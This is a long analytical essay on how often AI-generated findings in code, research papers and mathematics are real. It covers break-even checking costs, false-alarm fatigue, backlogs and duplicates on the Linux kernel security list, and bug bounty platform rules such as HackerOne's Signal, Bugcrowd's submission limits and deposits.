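The definition of a real finding matters just as much when an AI looks for mistakes in published research. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its findings matched a known error.

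At that hit rate, there are about fifteen false findings for every real one. With the engineer's costs, finding an error would have to be worth about $970 to justify the checking. A scientist would probably find the checking worthwhile if it could spare her a retraction, even if each false finding took her several hours instead of half an hour. But the model would miss about four out of five serious errors, so she couldn't assume a paper was sound after working through the model's findings.

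Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, report a far higher hit rate for a checker built on GPT-5. They ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and journals, and experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported. The experts agreed that 263 of these, or 83%, were mistakes.

GPT-5 is newer than o3, which may explain some of the difference. But the experts also accepted any objective mistake, such as a wrong formula or an incorrect number in a table, whereas SPOT counts only the errors on its list. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported roughly four to six mistakes per paper. If the papers in SPOT were similar, they would contain several hundred mistakes that aren't on the list, and a model that pointed one out would be marked wrong. The 6.1% may therefore understate how often o3 was right. The 83% overstates how often a finding would matter, because most of the mistakes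 were minor.

### Usability problems

Few studies compare the false findings of AI with those of people on the same task. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) asked four experienced inspectors and two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for usability problems in screenshots of a software prototype. A usability problem is anything that makes a program hard to use, such as an error message that doesn't explain how to recover.

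According to the abstract, the inspectors had the highest hit rate and found the most problems overall. The AI models reported more false problems and more duplicates, but also found many new problems. According to the introduction, however, the AI models had the higher hit rate. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether inspectors or AI models are more often wrong, and it covers only one prototype and two models that are now old.

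Campos and colleagues also found that inspectors and AI models did best together. If a company already employs inspectors and half of the AI's real findings are already on their list, V falls by half and the break-even hit rate roughly doubles.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table shows how much each hit rate can change even when the findings stay the same. Ranking these rates is therefore not enough to conclude, for example, that AI is better at finding mistakes in papers than vulnerabilities in code.

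| Findings | Strict definition | Hit rate | Broad definition | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on curl (5) | Vulnerability | 20% | Any bug | 40% |
| OSS Scanner on curl (45) | Vulnerability | 11% | Any bug | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox (112) | Vulnerability | 20% | Any bug | 100% |
| Gemini on Erdős problems (200) | New solution | 2.5% | Correct proof | 31.5% |

The Mythos scan had a higher hit rate than OSS Scanner on the strict definition but a much lower one on the broad definition. The broad rate leaves out about twenty ordinary bugs in the Mythos scan, which would bring it close to OSS Scanner's. Carlini and colleagues described the same 112 Firefox reports as all real, and both their description and the one given here are accurate.

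The base rate differs too. Pesoli and colleagues cite 271 bugs that Mozilla credited to Mythos Preview in a single release of Firefox, 180 of them high-severity. The same model found one minor vulnerability in curl. Firefox may have had more bugs to find, but Mozilla also put far more effort into the search, running many machines in parallel and testing each suspected bug automatically. The hit rate for Firefox can't be calculated without knowing how many candidates Mozilla rejected.

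In mathematics, a hit rate on one set of problems also may not apply to another. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026, and cautions that they aren't a sample of all mathematics. A system that settles a fair number of neglected problems may settle none that experts have worked on for decades.

Most of these findings had also been through very different filters before a person saw them. Mythos Preview confirmed each candidate against curl's source code before listing it. Gemini's system cut 700 problems to 212 candidates. But Semgrep's researchers read everything the two agents reported. A filter like the engineer's would have roughly tripled Claude Code's hit rate.

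Finally, people are more likely to publish good results. Suppose many projects each receive five findings from a tool with a true hit rate of 14%. Nearly half of the projects will get no real findings. If those projects publish nothing and the rest publish their hit rates, the average published hit rate will be 26%, although every published figure is correct.

In mathematics the gap may be larger, because researchers seldom announce that an AI has failed to solve something. *OEIS Open* points out that reports of solved problems don't disclose how many the AI attempted, so the success rate and average cost are unknown. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 claims about open problems, 14 of them connected with Erdős. It uses a language model to classify each claim from the researchers' own description, without checking the mathematics, and treats the results as evidence of what people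 are claiming. Unlike most researchers, Feng and colleagues published their 137 wrong proofs, and they too warn against one-sided reporting.

Pesoli and colleagues ask anyone who publishes AI-found vulnerabilities to report the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, the number sent to maintainers and the number accepted. They also ask for the hours spent on checking and the cost of failed runs. Readers could then apply their own definition of a real finding and decide how much a real finding is worth to them.

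Until such figures are common, the engineer would learn more from a trial on her own code than from any published rate. Checking 50 findings chosen at random would take her about 35 hours. If seven were real, she would know the hit rate to within about ten percentage points and could fix those seven flaws.

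## How false alarms erode trust and block the queue

In the program where only one function in 1,000 has a flaw, the engineer would lose $1,860 by checking everything the AI reports and nothing by ignoring the list. Someone who can ignore a source at no cost can always do at least as well with it as without it, so by this argument even a very unreliable AI is harmless.

The argument holds for a source she already knows is bad, but with a new source she has to check some findings before she can tell. If 14% of the findings were real, there would be only a 5% chance that the first 20 were all false, so she could reasonably give up after 20 false findings. By then she would have spent ten hours, or $1,000, finding out that the list wasn't worth checking.

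She may also be unable to ignore a report. At Google, reviewers usually hold up a code change until its author has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones (Sadowski et al., 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). The security team of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would rather look at a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability (Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation*, a revision of the kernel's reporting rules), so it has to read every report.

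### Fixing code that works

A false finding does more damage if someone acts on it. Curl's maintainers received 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, and they would have introduced a vulnerability if they had followed the advice in one of them.

Suppose the engineer fixes all eight real flaws on her list of 58 findings, but also changes some of the sound functions that were wrongly flagged and adds a new flaw each time. If she does this for more than 16% of the 50 false findings, the program ends up with more flaws than it started with. At a hit rate of 1.6%, the limit is below 2%.

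Linux developers have discussed this risk in connection with Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel changes. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a thread of reader comments on the news site LWN, says that Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in a test on changes that human reviewers had approved but that later needed a fix. Another reader, iabervon, replied that this measures only the benefit, and that the code would get worse if convincing but wrong comments led developers to introduce twice as many bugs as the tool caught. Paf thought the worry overblown, having never seen a Sashiko comment that firmly called for a fix and was wrong. Paf said the weaker comments were mostly phrased as doubts, often about code that was hard to read. This is one user's experience, and nobody in the thread had counted the bugs caused by bad advice.

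Even a correct finding can be risky to act on, because the repair might break something else. For this reason, many companies leave code alone if nobody has touched it for years. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010), an account of selling the bug-finding tool Coverity, calls this a reasonable rule. More tests reduce the risk. In November 2026, the maintainers of ext4, a Linux file system, submitted a large batch of mostly AI-generated fixes, along with new tests that make such patches safer to validate, according to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026).

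### The cry-wolf effect

After enough false alarms, people respond to real ones late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It differs from the tendency to overlook rare targets because here the person may not even look.

Bessey and colleagues saw false alarms erode trust among Coverity's customers. Once more than about 30% of reports were false, people started to ignore the tool. They also became quicker to dismiss complicated reports as false, including correct ones, which lowered their trust further. Some customers even dismissed reports of obvious errors. One wrongly insisted that the C standard lets a program write one position past the end of an array.

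The first few reports matter most. Bessey and colleagues suggest that a customer who sees about three false ones at the start will dismiss the tool. If the engineer read her list in random order, the first three findings would all be false 64% of the time. With a hit rate of 80%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. An AI with a low hit rate should therefore list the findings most likely to be true first, even if the engineer intends to check them all.

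Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, which psychologists call probability matching. An engineer who did this would check 14% of her list, picked at random, and gain about $550 instead of $3,925. She should check the whole list, because each finding on an unsorted list has the same 14% chance of being real and checking breaks even at 5.9%. On the list with a 1.6% hit rate, she would lose only about $30 by matching. Matching therefore limits her losses on bad sources, but it also gives up most of the gain from a source that is usually wrong and still worth checking.

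People can also make poor use of a fairly accurate aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which participants made yes-or-no judgments with an aid that had a d′ of 3, somewhat better than the engineer's AI at 2.5. The aid also stated how certain it was. Participants using it did about as badly as the least efficient model the researchers used for comparison, and they combined its judgments with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

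People also make the opposite mistake of relying on an aid too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* reports that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep relying on a poor one when they would do better to ignore it.

### The 70% threshold

In a 2007 synthesis of experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. This threshold differs from a break-even hit rate, so it doesn't mean the engineer's 14% is too low to justify checking the findings.

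Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, explain how Wickens and Dixon estimated the break-even reliability. They scored 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly hurt and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 in studies that tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

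Reliability here means accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly reports nothing. The engineer's AI is about 95% accurate, while an AI that never reported anything would be 99% accurate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough for controllers' main radar display. Controllers thought it gave too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues, who worked for the agency, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They found a threshold of 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. The program's accuracy was well above that range if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below it if they counted none.

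They also looked for a link between an aid's hit rate and its benefit, and found no reliable one. The table gives some of their data. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people did worse with the aid.

| Task | Reliability | Hit rate | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a drone, with an aid for a secondary task | 64% | 94% | −0.43 and −0.68 |
| Searching artificial images | 75% | 23% | 1.02 and 1.84 |
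| Screening baggage | 78% | 47% | 0.61 to 2.46 |
| Detecting artificial signals | 95% | 40% | 0.43 and 0.50 |

The aid with the highest hit rate in the table is the only one that did harm. The aid helped in all seven studies in which participants had a single task. The harm appeared in only two studies, both by the same research group, in which people were flying or operating an aircraft and the aid covered a less important task. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold.

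These experiments also leave out the value of a real finding, which is half of the break-even calculation. They are most relevant to an engineer who gets alerts while writing code. An engineer who sets aside an afternoon to go through a list of findings is more like the participants who had only one task.

### How many false reports developers accept

Companies that build static analysis tools set much stricter limits than the engineer's 5.9%. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks, and it usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. For years it left out checks for errors in programs that do several things at once. Such errors weren't especially hard to find, but many customers couldn't follow the explanation and would have mistaken a correct report for a false one.

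Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing useful in response, even if the warning is correct. It allows up to 10% of warnings in code review to be effective false positives, because people expect imperfect feedback there. It allows none in checks that stop a program from compiling, because a developer has to deal with them before continuing.

Google adopted these limits after a bad experience with FindBugs, a tool for Java programs. In 2009 Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Google later had the tool comment on code changes automatically. Developers lost confidence in it, which was one reason Google dropped it in 2011.

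Developers can now click "Not useful" on a warning, and Google switches off any analyser that gets too many of these clicks until its authors improve it. Developers complained about one check roughly once a week, but each time the warning was right and the developer had misunderstood it. The complaints stopped when Google reworded the message. Developers can therefore lose trust in a tool because of bad explanations as well as bad findings, and rewording a message takes much less work than improving the analysis.

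In the break-even formula, lost trust is part of F, the further damage from a false finding. The engineer would need a hit rate of 70% if F were about $1,800, which is plausible if each false finding has a 1% chance of making her team abandon a tool worth $180,000. She would need a hit rate of 90% if F were $7,150. But many of Google's warnings concern style or readability, and warnings that are barely worth reading need a high hit rate even if false ones do no lasting damage.

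Both limits come from the companies' own experience rather than from experiments, and some developers seem to tolerate far more false alarms. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* used code change history to classify Coverity's alerts in several projects. In the median project, 36.7% were actionable. Developers took a median of 96 days to fix an alert, although the fix was usually about four lines long.

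The hit rate a developer sees can also fall while the tool stays the same. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, notes that developers fix the real defects and leave the false reports, so the false ones accumulate. Suppose new code gives the engineer 8 real findings and 49.5 false ones every month, and the AI repeats every false one from earlier months. The hit rate falls from 14% in the first month to 7.5% in the second and 5.1% in the third, which is below her break-even rate. Coverity avoids this by recording which reports users have marked as false.

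The evidence on AI reviewers so far comes mostly from companies' and users' own accounts. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to avoid noise but didn't publish a figure for how much its engineers would tolerate.

### A queue that clears ten reports a week

False findings also take up time that a team could spend on true findings from other sources. Suppose a security team can resolve an average of μ = 10 reports a week, one at a time and in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a week, and some take much longer to resolve than others. W is the average time from a report's arrival to its resolution.

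If L reports are open on average, a new one has to wait for those L and then for its own turn, so W is (L + 1)/μ. The average number of open reports is also the number that arrive each week times the weeks each one stays open, so L is λW. Putting the two together gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Reports arriving per week | Average time to resolution | Reports open on average |
|---|---|---|
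| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If a team can check 10 reports a week and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year it is about 100, and a new report waits ten weeks. Delays get long even before the team reaches capacity, because it can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

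Suppose people send the team eight reports a week, half of them real, and an AI adds another 1.5. Every report now takes two weeks instead of half a week. If the AI's findings are as good as those on the engineer's list, they are worth $68 each after the cost of checking, or about $100 a week. But each week's four real reports from people stay open a week and a half longer. If leaving a flaw unfixed for a week costs more than about $17, the team is better off without the AI, even though each of its findings was worth checking.

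The team can avoid most of this by always handling people's reports first, even if that means interrupting work on an AI finding. People's reports then take half a week again, and the AI's take ten weeks on average. If the AI sends more than the team can handle, only the queue of AI reports grows. Ignoring the AI then has almost no downside again, but only if the team can tell which reports are the AI's.

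Teams often can't tell which reports are AI findings, because people submit them under their own names. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, who says organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He no longer expects to send his best work to some programmes he has contributed to for a decade, because they can't distinguish him from someone with no credibility. Other programmes have closed. If researchers like Shah leave, the hit rate of the remaining reports falls, and the people running the programme have less reason to read them.

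### Too many true findings

A higher hit rate doesn't necessarily shorten the queue, because real findings take the engineer longer to check than false ones. Suppose she receives 20 findings a week and has 20 hours to check them. At a hit rate of 14%, checking them all takes about 14 hours. At 90%, it takes 37 hours, so she can't finish in the time she has, although she would much prefer that list.

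The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week two years ago and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct, according to kernel developer Willy Tarreau's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. At that rate, a team that could clear ten reports a week would add at least 25 to its backlog every week. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that maintainers are "completely overwhelmed". The kernel project assigns CVE numbers very freely, so many of the vulnerabilities in that count are probably minor.

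Other findings are serious. In November, David Hildenbrand submitted a large set of fixes to the kernel's memory management, most of them for problems that Anthropic had reported. The problems included data loss and information leaks, and he described most of them as nasty, long-standing bugs. He said he had more fixes waiting, and wrote that it was bad to leave urgent ones for weeks but also bad to make too many changes shortly before a release.

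Daniel Stenberg warns that an "avalanche" of good reports will overload maintainers even more, and that some projects won't cope without more people.

Some true findings are useless because the code doesn't matter. The kernel contained a driver called vme_user that no longer had any users, but people's AI tools kept finding "security bugs" in it. In November Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, proposed deleting the driver so that people would stop wasting time on it. Deleting it would prevent all future findings about it, which checking can't do.

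### Duplicates on the kernel security list

When many people run similar AI tools on the same code, they find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May 2026 about "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list. He wrote that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

A duplicate is a true finding, so it raises the hit rate if every true report counts as a hit. But once a team knows about a flaw, another report of it has a V close to zero, so it counts the same as a false finding in the break-even calculation. Suppose five people report each flaw. The engineer spends $200 confirming the flaw and $50 recognising each of the four duplicates, so she earns $600 from a $1,000 flaw instead of $800. With more than sixteen duplicates per flaw, she would lose money even though every report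 was correct.

A larger backlog can also bring in more duplicate reports, because people keep finding a bug until someone fixes it. Suppose a team can handle ten reports a week and eight new bugs arrive each week. Each unfixed bug attracts another report every ten weeks on average, and a duplicate takes as long to deal with as a new bug. Once 20 bugs are open, duplicates add two reports a week and the team is at its limit. With more than 20 open, reports arrive faster than the team can clear them, and the backlog tends to keep growing.

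Keeping the security list private made this worse. As Torvalds wrote in the post that SoylentNews reproduces, reporters can't see one another's reports, so they can't tell that theirs is a duplicate. Projects normally keep vulnerabilities private so that attackers don't learn of them before a fix is ready, but Torvalds argued that a bug anyone can find with a standard AI tool isn't secret. In an email exchange with Tarreau, Kroah-Hartman agreed "violently" after two months of duplicates.

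In a revision of the rules, Tarreau therefore tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Tarreau adds that most reports reaching the security team are ordinary bugs, and that sending these to the security list uses up capacity that other reports need. By December, Rudra (2026) was reporting in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that AI-found bugs go through the public process with no period of secrecy.

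Publishing the reports lets people check for duplicates before sending one and lets more developers help with the fix, but it also helps any attacker who hasn't yet run the same tools. It doesn't reduce the number of bugs that someone has to deal with. Tarreau worried that reports would now flood individual maintainers, some of whom had never received one and might be intimidated by a long, AI-written report.

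Torvalds asked people who find a bug with AI to understand the bug and write a patch before reporting it. That saves a maintainer the work of writing the fix, but someone still has to review it. The maintainer of the kernel's clock drivers wrote in November that he still had several sets of AI-generated fixes to review.

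## Reputation and submission limits on bug bounty platforms

Bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty schemes for many companies, decide who can send reports and who gets paid. That gives them more power than Torvalds, who could only ask people to understand a bug before reporting it.

Most bug bounty reports were invalid long before AI could write them. *Introducing Reputation*, a HackerOne post last edited in 2015, gives the share of valid reports as an average of 19% across the company's programmes and 4.6% at Facebook. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's own records, most reports to Google don't lead to any product bug.

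### The reporter's break-even point

The reporter gets the bounty if a finding is real, while the receiver pays for checking it either way. Let B be the bounty, c<sub>s</sub> the cost of submitting a finding and p the chance that it is real. The reporter gains on average if pB is more than c<sub>s</sub>, so his break-even hit rate is

$$p_r = \frac{c_s}{B}$$

Suppose the engineer's company pays $500 for each confirmed flaw. A reporter runs an AI on the company's code and spends $5 worth of his time submitting each finding, so he makes money if more than 1% of his findings are real. After paying the bounty, the company gains only $300 from a real finding, enough to cover the cost of dismissing six false ones. Its break-even rate therefore rises from 5.9% to one in seven, or 14%. If a finding's chance of being real is between 1% and 14%, the reporter gains on average by submitting it, but the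 company loses on average by checking it.

In the program with one flaw in 1,000 functions, the AI's list has about 51 findings, of which 0.8 are real on average. A reporter who submits the whole list earns about $146, while the company loses about $2,260.

Competition between reporters makes this worse. According to Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, only the first person to report a vulnerability qualifies for a cash reward. Someone who spends a day verifying a finding may lose the reward to someone who reported it without checking.

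A company can raise the reporter's threshold by paying less, by making reports more work to submit or by charging for false ones. If a false finding costs him K, his break-even rate becomes

$$p_r = \frac{c_s + K}{B + K}$$

This has the same form as the receiver's p*, with the reporter's costs and reward in place of hers.

| Change to the example | Reporter's break-even hit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
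| Bounty cut to $100 | 5% |
| $50 deposit, lost on one false finding in five | 2.9% |
| $50 deposit, lost on every false finding | 10% |
| $78 deposit, lost on every false finding | 14% |

If the company kept the $50 deposits, the money would also cover the half hour it takes to dismiss each false finding. Stuart Schechter proposed charging testers what it costs to process their reports, but the idea had not caught on by 2016 because it would have kept many people away. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Cantina, a bounty platform, now takes a deposit with each submission. Cantina keeps the deposit for spam and low-effort AI reports but refunds it for honest mistakes, so its rule is closer to the third row than to the fourth.

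Losing a reputation point is like forfeiting a deposit if it reduces the reporter's future income, so the loss doesn't matter to someone who doesn't plan to submit again.

These calculations assume that reporters know roughly how often their findings are real, but some don't. Daniel Stenberg says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that people pass his follow-up questions to an AI and paste back the answer. A reporter who trusts an AI's stated confidence of 90% would submit the finding under any of the rules in the table. Platforms therefore also restrict people with poor records, which works even on those who misjudge their chances.

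### HackerOne's points and Signal

Each reporter on HackerOne starts with 100 points. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists how the total changes when a programme closes a report.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted as valid ("triaged") or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a report later resolved, sent before that report became public | +2 |
| Duplicate of a report that was already resolved | 0 |
| Informative | 0 |
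| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A report that earns a bounty brings another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the bounty compares with the programme's average. Ignoring these bonus points, a reporter who values each point at about $20 would need a 14% chance of being right to justify sending a finding that might be marked "not applicable". That would bring the reporter's threshold into line with the company's.

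Total points reward people for sending many reports, so HackerOne also calculates Signal, the average number of points per report. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09 because more of her reports are valid. Signal runs from −10 to 7 and leaves out the extra points for bounties.

Programmes can set a minimum Signal anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, based on the reporter's last 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0.0 as the usual default and recommends 1.0 for new programmes or teams that want fewer reports. If every report either earns 7 points or loses 5, a minimum Signal of S requires a hit rate of (S + 5)/12.

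| Minimum Signal | Hit rate needed if false reports are "not applicable" | Hit rate needed if false reports are "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | 53% |
| 0.0 | 42% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 65% |
| 3.0 | 67% | 76% |

All of these are well above the company's break-even rate of 14%. If 30% of a researcher's reports are real, the company gains an average of $55 per report after paying bounties. But if the other 70% are "not applicable", the researcher's Signal is −1.4, too low for even the most lenient setting.

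In other cases the rule is too generous, because Signal excludes duplicates, reports that reporters close themselves and "informative" reports, which a programme acknowledges but doesn't pay for. Someone with five resolved reports, five marked not applicable and 40 marked informative has a Signal of 1.0, although only one in ten of their reports was real. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a programme marks weak reports as informative or as not applicable.

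People below a programme's minimum can still send trial reports. Each person has three, shared across all the programmes whose requirements they don't meet. If any of their reports is accepted as valid, they immediately get all three back. A duplicate of a valid report that wasn't yet public restores one. Otherwise, they have to wait 90 days after using the third before sending more.

This is stricter than the previous rule, which freed up a report every 30 days whatever the outcome. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that the new wait is deliberately long because it doesn't require the reporter to find anything. A reporter with a 1.6% hit rate has a 5% chance that at least one of three trial reports is real, compared with 88% for a reporter with a 50% hit rate.

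A submission limit also gives a researcher a reason to choose carefully. A finding with a 2% chance of being valid is worth sending if he can send everything, but if he can send only three reports, it takes the place of a better one. The limit improves his choices only if he can tell which of his findings are better.

### Bugcrowd's limits

Bugcrowd awards 40 points for a critical vulnerability, 20 for high-priority, 10 for moderate and 5 for low. Duplicates earn 10 points if critical and 5 if high-priority. The scale has no negative points, but false reports lower a reporter's accuracy, the share of their submissions that are valid. According to Plushcap's *How We Measure Researcher Performance*, a summary of a Bugcrowd post, reporters need an accuracy above 50% over 90 days to receive invitations to private programmes.

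Under Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*, reporters below the same 50% mark can send only six submissions a week to the bounty programmes that Bugcrowd manages. This cap lasts at least seven days. Bugcrowd applies the test once someone has made ten submissions in 90 days. New accounts have the same weekly cap and can have only one submission awaiting review at a time.

A weekly cap limits the damage from bad reports, but sending them can still be profitable. In the $500 example, someone with a 2% hit rate would gain $5 per report, or $30 a week from six reports, while the company would lose about $258. A hundred such reporters could still send 600 reports a week.

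Oyama and colleagues describe several other rules. Immunefi allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until one is paid, and Code4rena caps submissions according to a reporter's record. Sherlock has withheld payouts from people with too few valid reports since 2023, before the surge in AI reports. In March 2026 Bugcrowd, whose queue volume had risen by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who mass-submit low-effort reports hoping some will pay.

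### The AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built automated systems to find and fix vulnerabilities. In the final, a system earned up to 2 points for an input that reliably crashed a program and up to 6 for a patch that fixed a flaw. The organisers then multiplied its points on each piece of software by a factor that depended on its accuracy. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the formula, where r is the share of counted submissions that are accurate:

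$$\text{accuracy multiplier} = 1 - (1-r)^4$$

The multiplier is 1 if every submission is accurate, 0.94 if half are, 0.59 if one in five is and 0.19 if one in twenty is, so it falls sharply only when most submissions are wrong.

A system that had submitted ten accurate crashes, worth 2 points each, and ten inaccurate ones would have a score of 18.75. Another accurate crash would add 2.12 points and another inaccurate one would subtract 0.26, so submitting again is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least 11%. If the system had submitted only the ten accurate crashes, a wrong guess would lower the score by about a thousandth of a point, so almost any guess would be worth making.

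That would be a poor rule for an engineer who has to read every report, but in the contest a computer could run each input to see whether it caused a crash. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy and cancel out any points a team could gain by brute force. They didn't penalise duplicate crashes. They also didn't penalise patches that built correctly but failed the software's other tests, because developers often revise patches after a failed test. But a system that paired a patch with a crash it didn't fix lost as many points as a correct pairing would have earned, so a pairing was worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong.

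DARPA puts the average cost per task in the contest at about $152. At that cost, a system that earned a $5,000 bounty on one task in 33 would break even, so its owner could profit from bug bounties even if the system failed on nearly every task.

### Why reporters don't check

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled how much reporters would check their findings before submitting them. In the model, reporters divide their time between looking for flaws and validating what they have found, then submit every finding they have confirmed or haven't checked.

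$$\text{reporter's gain} = \text{bounty} \times \text{valid findings} - \text{value of an hour} \times (\text{hours searching} + \text{hours validating})$$

Without a rule against invalid reports, the bug hunter submits all his findings without checking them. Checking would take time and wouldn't change the number of valid findings he submits.

Laszka and colleagues compared three rules. The first accepts reports only from people above a minimum accuracy, much like HackerOne's Signal requirement. The second limits how many reports each person can send. The third, which they proposed and call a validation reward, deducts money for each invalid report and can be paired with a higher bounty.

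In the numerical example, a valid report is worth ten times what it costs to process any report, and 20% of a reporter's unchecked findings are valid. If the organisation sets the bounty that would be best for it without any rule, it breaks even at a hit rate of about 13%. It therefore gains even from reporters who check nothing, and the rules increase that gain by the amounts below.

| Rule | All reporters good at validating | Some reporters much worse at it |
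|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the bounty was fixed in the first and could vary in the second. But when reporters differ, the deduction clearly does best. Good validators start checking once the deduction exceeds about 6% of the cost of processing a report, and poor ones once it exceeds 50%. With a deduction, a poor validator can pay for some mistakes and keep reporting, while a minimum accuracy forces him to spend a lot of time validating or leave.

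The limit on reports was also the easiest rule to get wrong. A limit that was too strict left the organisation worse off than having no rule, because people spent less time searching. None of the rules helped when the bounty was too low. Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017), in *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery*, again cite misaligned incentives as a reason bounty programmes are hard to run at scale.

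These percentages come from a model with invented inputs, and evidence from real platforms is limited. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began its improvements in 2015, and around 25% after it introduced Signal requirements and limits on reports. Both figures come from the company that designed the rules, and they don't show how many valid reports the rules kept out.

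### What a company loses when reporters leave

Oyama and colleagues modelled that loss. In their model, reporters and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Deposits, identity checks and demands for proof make reporting harder, so some researchers give up. The rules don't affect attackers, who never use the platform, so they find more of the flaws first. The company spends less on checking reports but suffers more break-ins.

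In one calculation, stricter rules cut the number of expert reporters from about 26 to 9. If checking reports cost nothing, the rules would raise the company's costs from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. They save the company money only when checking makes up more than about 13% of its combined spending on bounties, break-ins and checking. That threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from a break-in.

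This result assumes that the company keeps the same bounty when the rules change. In the paper's calculations, a company that adjusts its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can already reduce the number of reporters by paying less.

The model probably makes the rules look worse than they are. It assumes that the number of reports rises with the effort experts put into searching, and it leaves out the flood of AI reports that led platforms to adopt the rules. Requiring proof would work much better than the model predicts if it drove away people who forward unchecked AI output but few experts. However, Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that the rules also affect capable researchers. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, but reviewers marked the reports "informative" because they wanted proof that the company could get only by carrying out an attack.

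### curl stops paying

Stenberg told Computer Weekly that more than 15% of the reports curl received before 2025 were confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports doubled from the year before. Early in 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards that January.

curl also left HackerOne, but returned a month later, still without rewards, because email and GitHub had worked less well for handling reports. In April, Stenberg said that bad AI reports were no longer a problem. According to Help Net Security, the number of reports had risen and the confirmed share was higher than in 2024.

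The reporter's formula predicts some of this. Without a bounty, nobody can make money by sending curl's maintainers reports that are unlikely to be valid. But AI models also improved during those months, which would have raised the hit rate anyway, and we can't separate the two effects with data from a single project.

Ending rewards could also drive away good researchers. Stenberg said paying them had let curl compete for experts who hunt bugs full-time. The project still confirmed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2026, but some came from companies that scan curl with their own AI tools and don't need its bounties. Those companies might not scan a less famous project.

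Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, suggests lowering bounties instead, since AI has made bugs cheaper to find. In the $500 example, a bounty of about $77 would make the reporter's and the company's break-even rates equal, at 6.5%. But a researcher wouldn't spend two days looking for a flaw to earn $77. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft, also warns that any payment can attract "low-cost AI labour".

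### GitHub asks for a demonstration

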